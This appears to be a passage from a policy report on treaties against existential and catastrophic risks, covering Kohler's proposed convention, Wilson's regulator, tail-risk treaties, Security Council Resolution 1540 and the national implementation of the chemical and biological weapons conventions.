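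Kohler expects the treaty to take time and to conflict with existing law. He therefore wants states to add an "existential risk sanction clause" to their ordinary agreements, such as those on trade or aviation, whenever they amend them. The clause would let a party suspend its obligations towards another party that fails to act against an urgent existential risk. If some parties to an agreement reject the clause, the rest should rescind the agreement and conclude a new one without them. Kohler thinks one major power could start this alone by pushing for the clause in its own agreements. Each agreement that includes the clause would give states more to lose by refusing to cooperate, even before the convention takes effect.

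### Why one treaty for every risk

States have so far made rules one hazard at a time. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, lists the targets that governments have set against existential risks. It names the Paris Agreement for climate change, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other arms control agreements for nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention for biological threats. The Regulatory Institute argues for a general treaty mainly because an existing convention could cover a new danger without years of negotiation.

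That argument is sound for institutions but weaker for rules. If the convention were in force, the panel, the voting rule and the sanctions procedure would be ready when a new danger appeared. But a health ministry could not work out from a duty to "counter" the danger which experiments to license or what inspectors should look for. States would still have to negotiate those details, which is often the slow part of making a treaty.

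The Institute also points out that some risks combine several technologies in ways that no existing treaty fully covers. An AI system that helps people design pathogens is a plausible example, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapon but does not regulate the software. A single convention could also use the same procedures for every hazard, which the Institute considers more efficient than harmonising many separate treaties.

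The Institute's argument about sovereignty is more speculative. It says that existing agreements respect each state's territory and rule out very intrusive measures because they deal with ordinary dangers, and that states might give up more sovereignty when survival is at stake. The record on nuclear weapons offers little support for this. Nuclear war is the clearest threat to survival, yet no nuclear-armed state has let a majority of other states decide what happens to its arsenal. The United States and Russia did accept inspectors under New START, but the access was reciprocal and the treaty capped the number of visits.

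The Institute's last reason is that some places are outside any government's control, including territories that a state governs only in name. At sea, a laboratory could operate on a ship registered in a weak state, since modern gene editing does not need a large building. The Institute says that more than half of the globe's surface lies outside the zones that states claim, though the usual estimate is a little under half. On the high seas, only the state where a ship is registered may normally board it. This is a real gap, but a narrower agreement could close it. The United States already has agreements with Panama, Liberia and other registry states that let it seek permission quickly to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction.

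The best argument for a general treaty is that nobody can write a specific one for a danger that nobody has identified. Lists of dangers also go out of date. In 2013 Wilson wanted a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk. Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey of eight hazards did not include nanotechnology. AI has since become central to the debate.

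### A laboratory that stays open

Suppose a government runs a laboratory that alters bird flu viruses to spread more easily between mammals, as scientists did with the H5N1 virus in 2011. The laboratory has had two small leaks. Other countries want it closed, but the government refuses, saying it needs the research for vaccines.

The other states would begin by asking the panel to declare an urgent existential risk. The host government could dispute that the risk is existential, because Kohler describes an existential risk as one that threatens all human life, and even a terrible influenza would probably leave survivors. The laboratory has also done the same experiments for years, so the host could argue that the danger is not growing and that waiting would do no harm. If the panel votes against the host anyway, its ruling will apply to engineered influenza as a type of risk, not to the particular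 laboratory. The host must then counter that risk, and it may claim that new air filters are enough. Kohler does not say who would decide whether they are.

The duty to ask for help does not apply, because this government can close the laboratory itself. The other governments could still offer to pay for a safer building or to store the viruses elsewhere, which may be the cheapest solution. A state may bind itself to ask for help, and the UN's International Law Commission included such a duty in its 2016 draft articles on disasters, so Kohler's view that the duty conflicts with existing law seems too pessimistic.

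If the host still refuses, the other parties may compel it by lawful means. If "lawful" covers only what international law already permits, they can protest, expel diplomats and end voluntary aid, all of which they could do without the treaty. If the treaty is supposed to make stronger measures lawful, it has to overcome the legal obstacles that Kohler acknowledges.

The sanction clause could add economic pressure, depending on what the host has agreed to.

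| What the host has accepted | What the other states may do |
| --- | --- |
| The convention, and trade agreements with the clause | Seek a panel vote, then suspend trade benefits |
| The convention, but trade agreements without the clause | Seek a panel vote; suspend trade benefits only if the convention allows it and no outside state loses rights |
| Trade agreements with the clause, but not the convention | Suspend trade benefits, though the host can deny that the risk is urgent, since it never accepted the panel |
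| Neither | Protest, end voluntary aid, or ask the Security Council to act |

Kohler is referring to the situation in the third row when he says that the clause could work before the convention does. The clause needs an agreed way of deciding which risks are urgent. Otherwise each government decides for itself, and one that wants to protect its steel industry could falsely claim that a competitor's country poses an existential risk.

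The clause also permits states to impose sanctions but does not require them to. Suppose closing the laboratory would cost the host 3 units, and each of nineteen other states can suspend trade, which costs the host 0.25 and the suspending state 0.1. Thirteen states must suspend trade before closing becomes the host's better choice. The other six can keep trading and be just as safe, so every government would prefer to leave the sanctions to others. A trading partner whose suspension alone costs the host 4 could make closing the better choice without help from other states, which is why so much of Kohler's plan depends on one major power. This does not help if the dangerous laboratory belongs to that power.

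### What the law allows other states to do

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. A badly run laboratory is not an armed attack, and the Charter prevails over other treaties, so bombing the laboratory would be unlawful even if 150 other states had ratified a convention that allowed it.

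The outcome is less clear if the host had ratified such a clause and so consented in advance. The idea has a precedent in the African Union's founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But lawyers disagree about whether earlier consent is still valid when the current government objects, and the Union has never used this power to send troops against a government's will. The Security Council could order the laboratory closed without a new convention, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order.

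Economic measures face a different obstacle in existing trade agreements. Kohler writes that a new agreement cannot override an earlier one unless every party to the earlier one agrees. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is somewhat looser. It usually lets states that belong to both treaties follow the later one among themselves, as long as the earlier treaty does not forbid this and its other parties keep their rights. The draft convention could therefore let its members suspend many trade obligations towards each other, but states that did not join would keep all their rights under the earlier trade agreement.

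International law also lets a state respond to a breach by suspending some of its own obligations towards the offender, provided the response is proportionate and does not involve force. Lawyers dispute whether states that have not been injured may do this, and before a leak happens it is hard to show that any state has been injured. A sanction clause would remove this doubt, which is probably its most useful legal effect.

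But a state has to accept the clause before anyone can use it, and a government with a dangerous laboratory has a strong reason to refuse. Kohler proposes rescinding the agreement and replacing it, which has worked before. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995, the United States and the European Community joined it and withdrew from the older trade agreement that it replaced. A country that rejected the new rules therefore lost its guaranteed access to their markets, which few countries could do without. The same threat would be much less credible against the United States or China, because the countries making it would lose so much themselves.

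Some agreements, such as those on sharing disease data, should never contain the clause, because neighbouring countries that stopped sharing data with the host would get less warning of a leak. The Vienna Convention also bars states from suspending humanitarian protections for individuals in response to a breach.

### Votes, definitions and the states that matter most

The panel's majority vote is meant to stop one government from blocking action, but it also gives powerful governments a reason not to join. Kohler's example of an urgent risk is climate change, though he grants that people dispute whether it is existential. If the panel ruled that it is, every party would have to counter climate change at home, and the others could put pressure on any oil producer that refused. A government that can foresee such a vote will probably stay out or ask for a veto.

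With 190 parties and one vote each, a two-thirds majority would need 127 states and could exclude all nine countries with nuclear weapons. An outvoted state could also leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that their withdrawal provisions mainly set out how a single state may leave. If the convention followed this pattern, a government that lost the vote on its laboratory could give notice of withdrawal and keep the laboratory open. A convention that banned withdrawal would bind its members more firmly, but fewer states would join.

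Voting rules can give more weight to the states whose conduct matters. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally let two-thirds of the parties make binding decisions only if they also accounted for at least half of the consumption of those chemicals. A similar rule for pathogens might require the support of countries with most of the high-risk laboratories. Those countries would then be more willing to join, but they could also use their votes to protect one another.

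A narrower definition would reduce the number of disputes but exclude much of what Rhodes and Kemp call catastrophic. If "existential" means a threat to all human life, for example, the convention would not cover a pandemic that killed a billion people. Lowering the threshold to 10% of the population would cover such a pandemic, but also more hazards that governments regard as their own business.

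### Replies from supporters of compulsion

*What if states don't listen?*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, defends the general idea of limiting sovereignty. It distinguishes governments that simply refuse to deal with a risk from those that do not understand it, cannot afford to deal with it or lack a good enough reason to try. It argues that people who work on existential risk can respond to the other cases with research, aid and persuasion, but have almost no way to respond to a flat refusal.

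Critics say that great powers will ignore any limit on their sovereignty. The essay replies that the United States has lost nearly half of its WTO cases and China a third, and that both generally respected the rulings because they accepted the trading system. This is a fair point about the past, but in 2017 the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body. The body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 and now has none, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

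Another objection is that strong countries would enforce the rules only against weak ones. The essay accepts that this might happen but argues that selective enforcement is better than none, since it would still prevent some catastrophes. That may be true once a treaty is in force, but weaker countries must first ratify it, and they are unlikely to do so if they expect to be its only targets. The essay also concedes that restrictions may drive dangerous work into hiding, but answers that this is true of nearly all existing limits on technology and that catching a few offenders may deter the rest. Catching them in biology would take good inspectors, because a small laboratory is easy to hide.

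One of the essay's examples of refusal suggests that bargaining can work better than compulsion. Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81% of the patients died. Its government stopped scientists from sharing virus samples with foreign laboratories, complaining that companies abroad would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

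Rhodes and Kemp recount that the WHO responded by making it easier to trace where samples went and by setting up a framework that includes stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for developing countries. The refusal was partly a demand for better terms. Trade sanctions might have produced the samples sooner, but they might also have ended cooperation with the country that had the most cases. Better terms may not resolve every refusal, since a government that wants a biological weapon may not accept any offer.

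### Wilson's regulator for emerging technologies

Kohler's outline does not give anyone the job of deciding whether the air filters are good enough. Wilson had proposed such a regulator seven years earlier. His treaty would start with three technologies and could add others later. He considered amending existing treaties, but concluded that they would need radical changes because their drafters were not thinking of catastrophic risks from new technology. He also wanted the treaty to be global, because research can move to another country. For instance, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning.

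An international body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would run the system. Wilson compares it to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The body could require permits, set laboratory safety rules, order reports from industry or ban a technology outright.

The body would act when the data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, and those who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle. The UN climate convention only says that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action, and a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets each country decide whether to take extra precautions. Wilson wanted a duty to act that was roughly uniform across countries, because an accident in one could harm all the others.

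When no amount of research can establish how likely a catastrophe is, Wilson suggests either requiring low-cost precautions against the worst outcome or restricting the technology until scientists can show that any harm would stay below the catastrophic level. The first option might require a fail-safe mechanism in an AI system that controls weapons, which is a modest demand. The second is much harder to meet, because a company might never be able to prove that a new technology cannot cause a catastrophe.

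Wilson's treaty would set much more specific rules for the bird flu laboratory than Kohler's would. The laboratory would have to register, give notice of certain experiments and open its records to international inspectors. If it held the most dangerous engineered pathogens, it would need BSL-4 containment, the highest standard of laboratory safety. Breaches would lead to substantial fines, and the government would be liable for significant damage caused by its failure to regulate. Citizens could also bring a case in a special national "science court" or a new international court, which would then rule on the argument about air filters.

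A majority or two-thirds of the member states could overrule the experts or change the treaty for everyone, including by adding a new technology. Wilson cites the Montreal Protocol as his model, but he is asking states to give up more control than they did under that treaty. Its binding votes mainly tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and each state could decide whether to ratify the amendments that added new groups of chemicals.

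Wilson's regulator also needs access. If the host government refuses to admit the inspectors, the other states are back at Kohler's fourth step, with the same limits on what they may do. The two proposals fit together fairly well, because Wilson provides the rules and the judges while Kohler concentrates on pressure, but a treaty that combined them would require even more of its members.

### Treaties triggered by warning signs

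Rhodes and Kemp call for research on "tail-risk treaties", which would deal with unlikely but extreme outcomes, and they connect these treaties with early warning signals. Their main example is climate law, which deals with the average outcome and has no mechanism for responding rapidly if the climate approaches a tipping point, beyond which a change becomes very hard to stop.

A treaty's strictest duties could take effect only when an agreed warning sign appears. For example, states might promise emergency emission cuts and shared food reserves if measurements showed that a major ocean current was failing. Governments may accept this more readily than duties that apply immediately, since they would pay most of the cost only if the danger became more likely.

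A warning can also reduce the incentive to free ride. In the earlier example with twenty states, a rule cost each state 2 and cut the world's expected losses by 10, so a state gained only 0.5 from its own rule. If a warning means that the danger is five times as likely, the same rule cuts expected losses by 50. Each state then gains 2.5 from its own rule, which is more than the cost of 2, so it has reason to adopt the rule even if no other state does. The treaty would mostly help by having the laws, equipment and money ready.

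Asteroid defence already uses a non-binding trigger of this kind. Space agencies start studying deflection when the chance of impact reaches 1%. This works because astronomers in many countries can check the numbers, and the warning usually comes years ahead. A dangerous laboratory is a bad candidate for such a trigger, because the first clear sign of a problem may be an outbreak. Governments may also hide data or dispute a measurement if accepting it would start an expensive programme.

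### Whether any government has taken the idea up

No government appears to have sponsored the Institute's draft or Wilson's treaty. The Institute invited others to lobby for its convention or to found an organisation for that purpose, and said it could not do this itself.

A draft treaty has little chance of being negotiated unless a government backs it. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, explain that only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on the General Assembly's agenda. More than 3,500 non-governmental organisations had consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, but only a state could propose treaty text there. The UN Environment Programme has experience starting treaties, but engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its mandate.

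Wilson and Baum tentatively prefer a new international body that would study emerging technologies first and draft a treaty later. They mention the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has governments and campaign groups as members and drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. They also warn of treaty fatigue. Some poor countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, and some rich ones dislike international law or do not want to pay for new obligations.

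Governments have been cautious even about much weaker general measures. Rhodes and Kemp note that a campaign for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General to propose procedures for convening an emergency response to global shocks, but gave him no power over any state.

Recent treaty drafts on AI concentrate on a single hazard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI development. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes a clause on countries that stay outside, under which parties would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous AI development anywhere. The clause would forbid a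 member from protecting an outsider against the other members, though it would not bind the outsider itself.

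## Security Council Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every state to pass laws prohibiting private groups and individuals from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Unlike a treaty, a UN Security Council decision can bind every UN member without its further consent. The resolution was a more direct attempt to close a gap in catastrophic-risk law in every country at once than any treaty has been.

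The United States led the effort and sponsored the draft with six other Council members, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom. One impetus, according to *Implementing Resolution 1540* (Olberg, 2006), was the 2003 exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had traded nuclear technology. Existing weapons treaties dealt mainly with the actions of governments, so a businessman who made parts for a foreign bomb programme might break no law in the country where he worked.

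### What the Council ordered

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to threats to international peace with decisions that bind all members. Chatham House explains that the Council could use this power because it declared the spread of these weapons to be such a threat, as it had in 1992. It had also used the power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 required states to criminalize the financing of terrorism.

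The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, points out that only the first three paragraphs create legal duties, because only they use the words "all states shall". Paragraph 1 forbids states to help non-state actors get the weapons. Non-state actors include terrorists, companies and officials who act without authority.

Paragraph 2 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons or their means of delivery, such as missiles. The laws must also cover attempts at any of these acts, and anyone who assists or finances them.

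Paragraph 3 deals with the weapons and with the materials and equipment that go into them. It requires four kinds of control:

- records and security for these items wherever people make, use, store or transport them
- physical protection
- border checks and policing against smuggling and illegal brokering
- controls on exports and on goods that pass through the country

Paragraph 2 requires states to make it a crime to turn a laboratory's anthrax into a weapon. Paragraph 3 requires them to ensure that the laboratory inventories and locks up its anthrax, and that customs officers know how to detect it.

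The Council never defined "appropriate" or "effective". Olberg contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has five pages of definitions. He also notes that the Council wrote "related materials" to avoid the contentious term "dual-use goods", which export-control officials had used for years. The vague wording made agreement easier, but it leaves parliaments unsure whether their laws meet the resolution's requirements.

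### Why the Council did not wait for a treaty

Supporters of the resolution argued that the danger was too urgent to wait for treaty negotiations. A smuggler needs only one country with lax laws, so a treaty that half the world's countries had ratified would still have left smugglers many countries to operate from.

Resolution 1540 bound all 191 UN members on the day of the vote, whereas a treaty amendment can take years to ratify. In July 2005, states adopted an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material that extended it to nuclear material in domestic use and storage. Two-thirds of the 112 parties had to ratify the amendment, and it took effect only in May 2016.

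The Council saved time partly by leaving most states out of the drafting. Four of the five permanent members worked on the text for about six months, and China became active only near the end. The ten elected members officially received it on 24 March 2004, five weeks before the vote. By then many governments and campaign groups knew about it and had pressed for a say. More than a third of all UN members spoke at an open meeting on 22 April, but they changed little in the text. States without nuclear weapons, for example, wanted duties on disarmament but got only a reference to it in the preamble. Olberg reports that one unnamed country complained that it had worked hard for a chance to speak and the drafters had then ignored it.

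### Reports and the matrix

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of its own fifteen members, to track how states implement the resolution. It first gave the Committee a two-year mandate and has extended that mandate several times, most recently to November 2032. A small group of experts does most of the detailed work.

States had six months to report on their laws, and 51 met the deadline. By June 2005, 119 had reported. Olberg read 48 of these reports and found that seven states had taken new measures under paragraph 2 since the resolution, while 18 mentioned no new measures of any kind. Yemen sent five lines stating that it had no such weapons. Olberg does not treat the low numbers as defiance, since few parliaments could have drafted and passed a law in six months.

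The experts record each state's measures in a matrix, a form with a field for each element of the resolution. In 2016 it had 332 fields on paragraphs 2 and 3. The experts draw on national reports and other official information, and the state can comment before the Committee approves the matrix. An "X" in a field means that the experts found evidence of a relevant measure. A question mark means that the evidence may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means that they had too little information.

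The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, its guide to the form, says that an X does not necessarily mean that the state has fully met its obligation, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. The matrices also count laws that predate the resolution and so were not caused by it, such as a 1996 Swiss act under which anyone who develops or trades in these weapons faces up to ten years in prison. A state with a blank may still have a good statute that nobody reported.

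### What the reviews found

The Committee held comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022. It recorded an average of 93 measures per state in 2008. The average rose to 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016, according to the Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). By April 2016, 176 states had sent at least one report. Of the 17 that had not, 13 were in Africa.

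The 2016 review also counted how many of 193 states had each prohibition. In each cell below, the first number is how many states had a law, and the second is how many had a penalty or other enforcement measure.

| Prohibited act | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Possession | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
| Transport | 110 / 104 | 106 / 106 | 97 / 95 |
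| Use | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Means of delivery | 41 / 37 | 116 / 93 | 105 / 68 |

Twelve years after the Council's order, the matrices showed no law against making biological weapons in 64 states and no penalty for it in 88. Biological weapons also had the lowest share of measures overall, at 42%, compared with 50% for chemical and 51% for nuclear weapons. This is the most serious gap for global catastrophic risk because a contagious pathogen could spread to every country, while a terrorist's nuclear or chemical weapon could kill a great many people in one place.

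States found it easier to pass prohibitions than to set up controls. They had in place 66% of the possible measures under paragraph 2, on prohibitions, and the Committee's totals imply about 42% under paragraph 3, which covers inventories, physical security and border controls. A prohibition takes one clause in a criminal code, while controls require trained staff and a budget every year. The differences between regions were even larger. African states had 28% of all possible measures in place, compared with 85% in the group that includes Western Europe, Canada and Australia.

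Some blanks in the matrix matter less than others. The Committee uses the same matrix for a Pacific island with no nuclear material as for a country with a large nuclear industry, and has suggested that it might take such differences into account. But it also points out that smugglers can route goods through states that produce nothing dangerous.

The evidence is mixed on how much of this law the resolution caused. The prohibitions are most common for chemical weapons, but a treaty already required many of those, so it explains part of the pattern. Delivery systems for nuclear weapons were the only field that no weapons treaty or terrorism convention covered, and the number of states with a law on them rose only from 40 in 2011 to 41 in 2016. This suggests that the Council's order achieved very little by itself. But the number of states that prohibited the transport of chemical weapons rose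 from 50 to 106 in the same five years, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require them to do so. Some of that rise may be due to better record-keeping, because the experts also added older laws that they had missed before.

Olberg found a more convincing effect in the early reports. Several states that had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1994 and 1997 began to implement it only after the resolution, and Indonesia sped up a plan it had already started. The resolution seems to have worked best by prompting states to fulfill duties they had already accepted but neglected.

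By the 2022 review, the shares had risen to 61% for nuclear, 58% for chemical and 50% for biological weapons, which were still last. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention took these figures from the background paper (BWC ISU, 2022). Part of the rise since 2016 may reflect a change in the questions, because the Committee approved a shorter form in 2017. As of November 2025, eight states had still not sent a first report (1540 Committee, *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair*, 2025).

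### From report to statute

The Philippines sat on the Council in 2004 and sponsored the resolution. It later reported to the Committee, but *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan, 2012) reports that there was still no completed matrix for the country at the end of 2010. In November 2015 the Philippines enacted the Strategic Trade Management Act, which cites Resolution 1540 and requires permits for trade in sensitive goods. Although the government was willing, it took eleven years to get from the vote to the statute, and officials took several more to set up the permit system.

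Costa Rica is at an earlier stage. It held workshops in August 2025 and April 2026 to prepare an action plan, a voluntary document in which a state sets out its gaps and priorities. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports that Germany funded the second workshop, which brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. The legislature will still have to vote on any new crime the plan proposes.

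The resolution sets no penalty for a breach, so the process relies on help. The Committee tries to match states that need lawyers, training or equipment with others that offer them, but this has worked poorly. Between the 2009 and 2016 reviews, it received 14 requests and 45 offers, and very few of the offers led to assistance that a state had requested, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016). The Committee revised the procedure in November 2024 to make it faster. In 2025 it received five new requests, and 46 states were offering help.

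### Laws on paper and laws in use

Even the second number in each cell of the table is a poor guide to enforcement in practice, because it shows only that a state has a penalty or similar measure available. A country can get its X without ever having inspected a laboratory or stopped a shipment, and the matrices do not count convictions or refused export licences. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 similarly told UNODA's representative and others that lists and licensing procedures were no longer enough to judge an export control system by.

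Some of the laws would also fail to secure convictions. Many states rely on anti-terrorism statutes, and the Committee notes that these generally require proof of terrorist intent, which Resolution 1540 does not. A dealer who sells bomb components purely for money could escape such a law, and such dealers were one of the reasons for the resolution.

Another difficulty is that most states do not report applying their weapons laws to acts abroad. Gibson and Shirazyan examined the matrices of 179 states and found only 51 that did so for any type of weapon, with 50 covering chemical weapons, 44 biological and 43 nuclear. In the 36 countries they studied more closely, the usual basis for applying the laws abroad was the offender's nationality or residence. A national of a state whose laws don't apply abroad could therefore move to a country with no such laws and work on these weapons there without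 breaking the law at home. These figures are from 2010, and several trading countries, including China and Malaysia, had no matrix to examine.

None of this shows whether the weapons have become harder for terrorists to get. Serious attempts are rare, and governments keep secret much of what they know about them, so a fall in the number of attempts would be hard to detect.

### The Committee in 2026

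The Committee began 2026 without a chair because Council members could not agree on how to allocate such posts. The United States therefore gave the annual briefing on 16 March, as Council president for that month. The expert group should have nine members but had six, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Each expert therefore had about 32 of the 193 state matrices to update, instead of about 21.

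Council members also disagree about how freely the experts may work. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. The United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia insists that the experts work under the Committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. When the experts can't attend, they lose a chance to meet the officials who draft the missing laws.

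The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. The Committee agreed on the review's method in December 2025. It has begun to update the matrices and invited states to send new information for them by the end of May 2026. All Council members said at the March briefing that the resolution still mattered.

### Fifteen states as a world legislature

Many governments and lawyers objected to how Resolution 1540 was made, even when they shared its aim. A parliament can refuse to ratify a treaty, but this resolution bound all 191 UN member states and was adopted by only the fifteen on the Council, five of which have a veto. The Charter's drafters seem to have intended the Council's emergency powers for particular crises, such as one country invading another, whereas Resolution 1540 is a general rule with no end date. At the open meeting, India argued that such lawmaking could upset the balance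 between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. India also sent the Council a letter on the eve of the vote, according to the UN Security Council's record of the adoption.

Defenders reply that every member accepted Chapter VII when it joined the UN, and that the Charter does not limit threats to the peace to single events. The resolution also lets each parliament write its own law under its own procedures, and paragraph 5 protects existing rights and obligations under the three main weapons treaties. Some critics who accepted the urgency told the Council to give the duties an expiry date and encourage negotiations on a treaty to replace them. That was a sensible compromise, though a government that disliked the duties could have waited for them to expire. The Council set a time limit only on the Committee.

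The legal reply is fairly strong, but it does not address the political complaint that most states had no vote on a rule they must pay to carry out. This complaint did not always stop states from acting. India protested, but about fourteen months later, in June 2005, it passed its own law against unlawful dealings in these weapons, partly because it was seeking nuclear trade with the United States. In February 2026, India and UNODA trained officials from nine countries to implement the resolution.

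### A risk from a permanent member

The resolution required little of the states that wrote it. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and it does not oblige them to give up any. It regulates private actors, whom all five wanted to control. Much of the new work fell on countries with less administrative capacity.

A permanent member, however, can veto any order to address a risk that it creates itself. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Council to set up an investigation. The United States and Ukraine denied the charge, and many governments did not believe it. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it and the ten elected members abstained. The proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.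 If better evidence had persuaded all ten elected members to vote for it, it would still have failed, because a single permanent member's vote against it was enough to block it.

The method could work again where the danger comes from private actors and the permanent members would gain from a common rule. Companies that make DNA to order are a possible case. A permanent member that already required its own firms to check orders for dangerous sequences would have good reason to impose the same duty on their foreign competitors. A resolution restricting the most capable AI models would be much harder to pass, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and either government could veto it.

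## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, two treaties already required most states to pass similar laws. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. Each bans a whole class of weapons and obliges its parties to enforce the ban at home. Almost every country belongs to both. The CWC has 193 parties and the BWC 189, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. But only the CWC has inspectors and a large permanent organisation, so comparing the two helps show what a treaty needs besides a duty to legislate. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons differ too.

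### Two duties to legislate

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings in Geneva, says that a treaty without effective national implementation is essentially a declaration of intent.

The article lets each government decide which measures are necessary. It does not mention criminal law or require governments to report what they have done. It also does not mention using the weapons, so a parliament that copied the article into its penal code would not make an attack a crime in itself. Rhodes and Kemp explain that the ban extends to use through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. This indirect ban is enough between governments, but a criminal court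 needs a clearer text.

Article VII of the CWC is more specific. Each party must pass penal legislation, apply it to its own nationals abroad, set up a national authority and report its measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. Article VI also requires parties to regulate toxic chemicals so that people make and use them only for peaceful purposes, as *National Implementation Measures* explains. The paper is by VERTIC, which helps states draft such laws.

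### A ban on purposes

Both conventions define a weapon mainly by its purpose. The BWC covers any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, if its type or quantity has no peaceful justification. The CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. So neither ban needs an amendment when scientists invent a new agent or chemical.

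The CWC's ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on its lists. Chlorine is unlisted and waterworks use it every day, but Syria breached the convention when its forces dropped it on people. The ban also covered the nerve agents known as Novichoks in 2018, when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, although the parties did not add these agents to the lists until 2019.

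The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals companies must declare and which sites inspectors examine most closely. A new nerve agent is illegal even before the schedules list it, but it may escape routine checks until the parties update them.

A ban based on purpose is also harder to apply from day to day. A customs officer can check a shipment against a list but cannot tell what the buyer intends, and a vaccine laboratory may hold the same bacterium as a weapons laboratory. A workable national law usually needs both a broadly defined crime that courts can apply and a list that licensing officials can check.

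### How the chemical regime works

Verification begins with paperwork. In the United Kingdom, companies, universities and public bodies report on their chemicals to the government, which passes the information on to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, each report on the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end, and plans for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group, are due at least 90 days before the new year begins.

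Inspectors then visit declared sites to check the reports. The OPCW can also investigate an alleged attack or carry out a challenge inspection, which any party may request if it suspects another of cheating, though none is known to have done so. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) outlines the whole system. The OPCW planned 200 routine inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, below its normal 241, and in March 2026 the UK government was still calling for a return to 241 (UK government, 2026).

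These checks give governments a practical reason to legislate. A ministry cannot declare what private companies produce unless it can compel them to disclose it, and inspectors need legal authority to enter a private plant. A country with a chemical industry but no statute will soon miss a deadline that the OPCW and other parties can see, whereas the BWC sets no such deadlines.

Many parties were slow to legislate. In 2003, six years after the CWC took effect, only about a third said they had laws covering all its key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). That October, the parties agreed on an action plan that set a target date of late 2005 and offered help with drafting. The OPCW supplied model laws and reviewed national bills.

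By July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties, or 67%, had laws covering all the "initial measures". Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or not told the OPCW about one. These figures come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The initial measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare:

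- definitions that match the convention
- controls on toxic and scheduled chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- criminal law that applies abroad
- a legal basis for more detailed regulations
- a national authority

The figures of a third and two-thirds are only roughly comparable, because the parties adopted new criteria in 2013. The rise also cannot be attributed entirely to the action plan, because six months after the plan the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required many of the same laws.

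Progress has been slow in recent years. The number of parties with all the initial measures rose from 118 (OPCW, 2021) to 128 (OPCW, 2024). At the average pace since 2021 of three states a year, the remaining 63 would need another 21 years.

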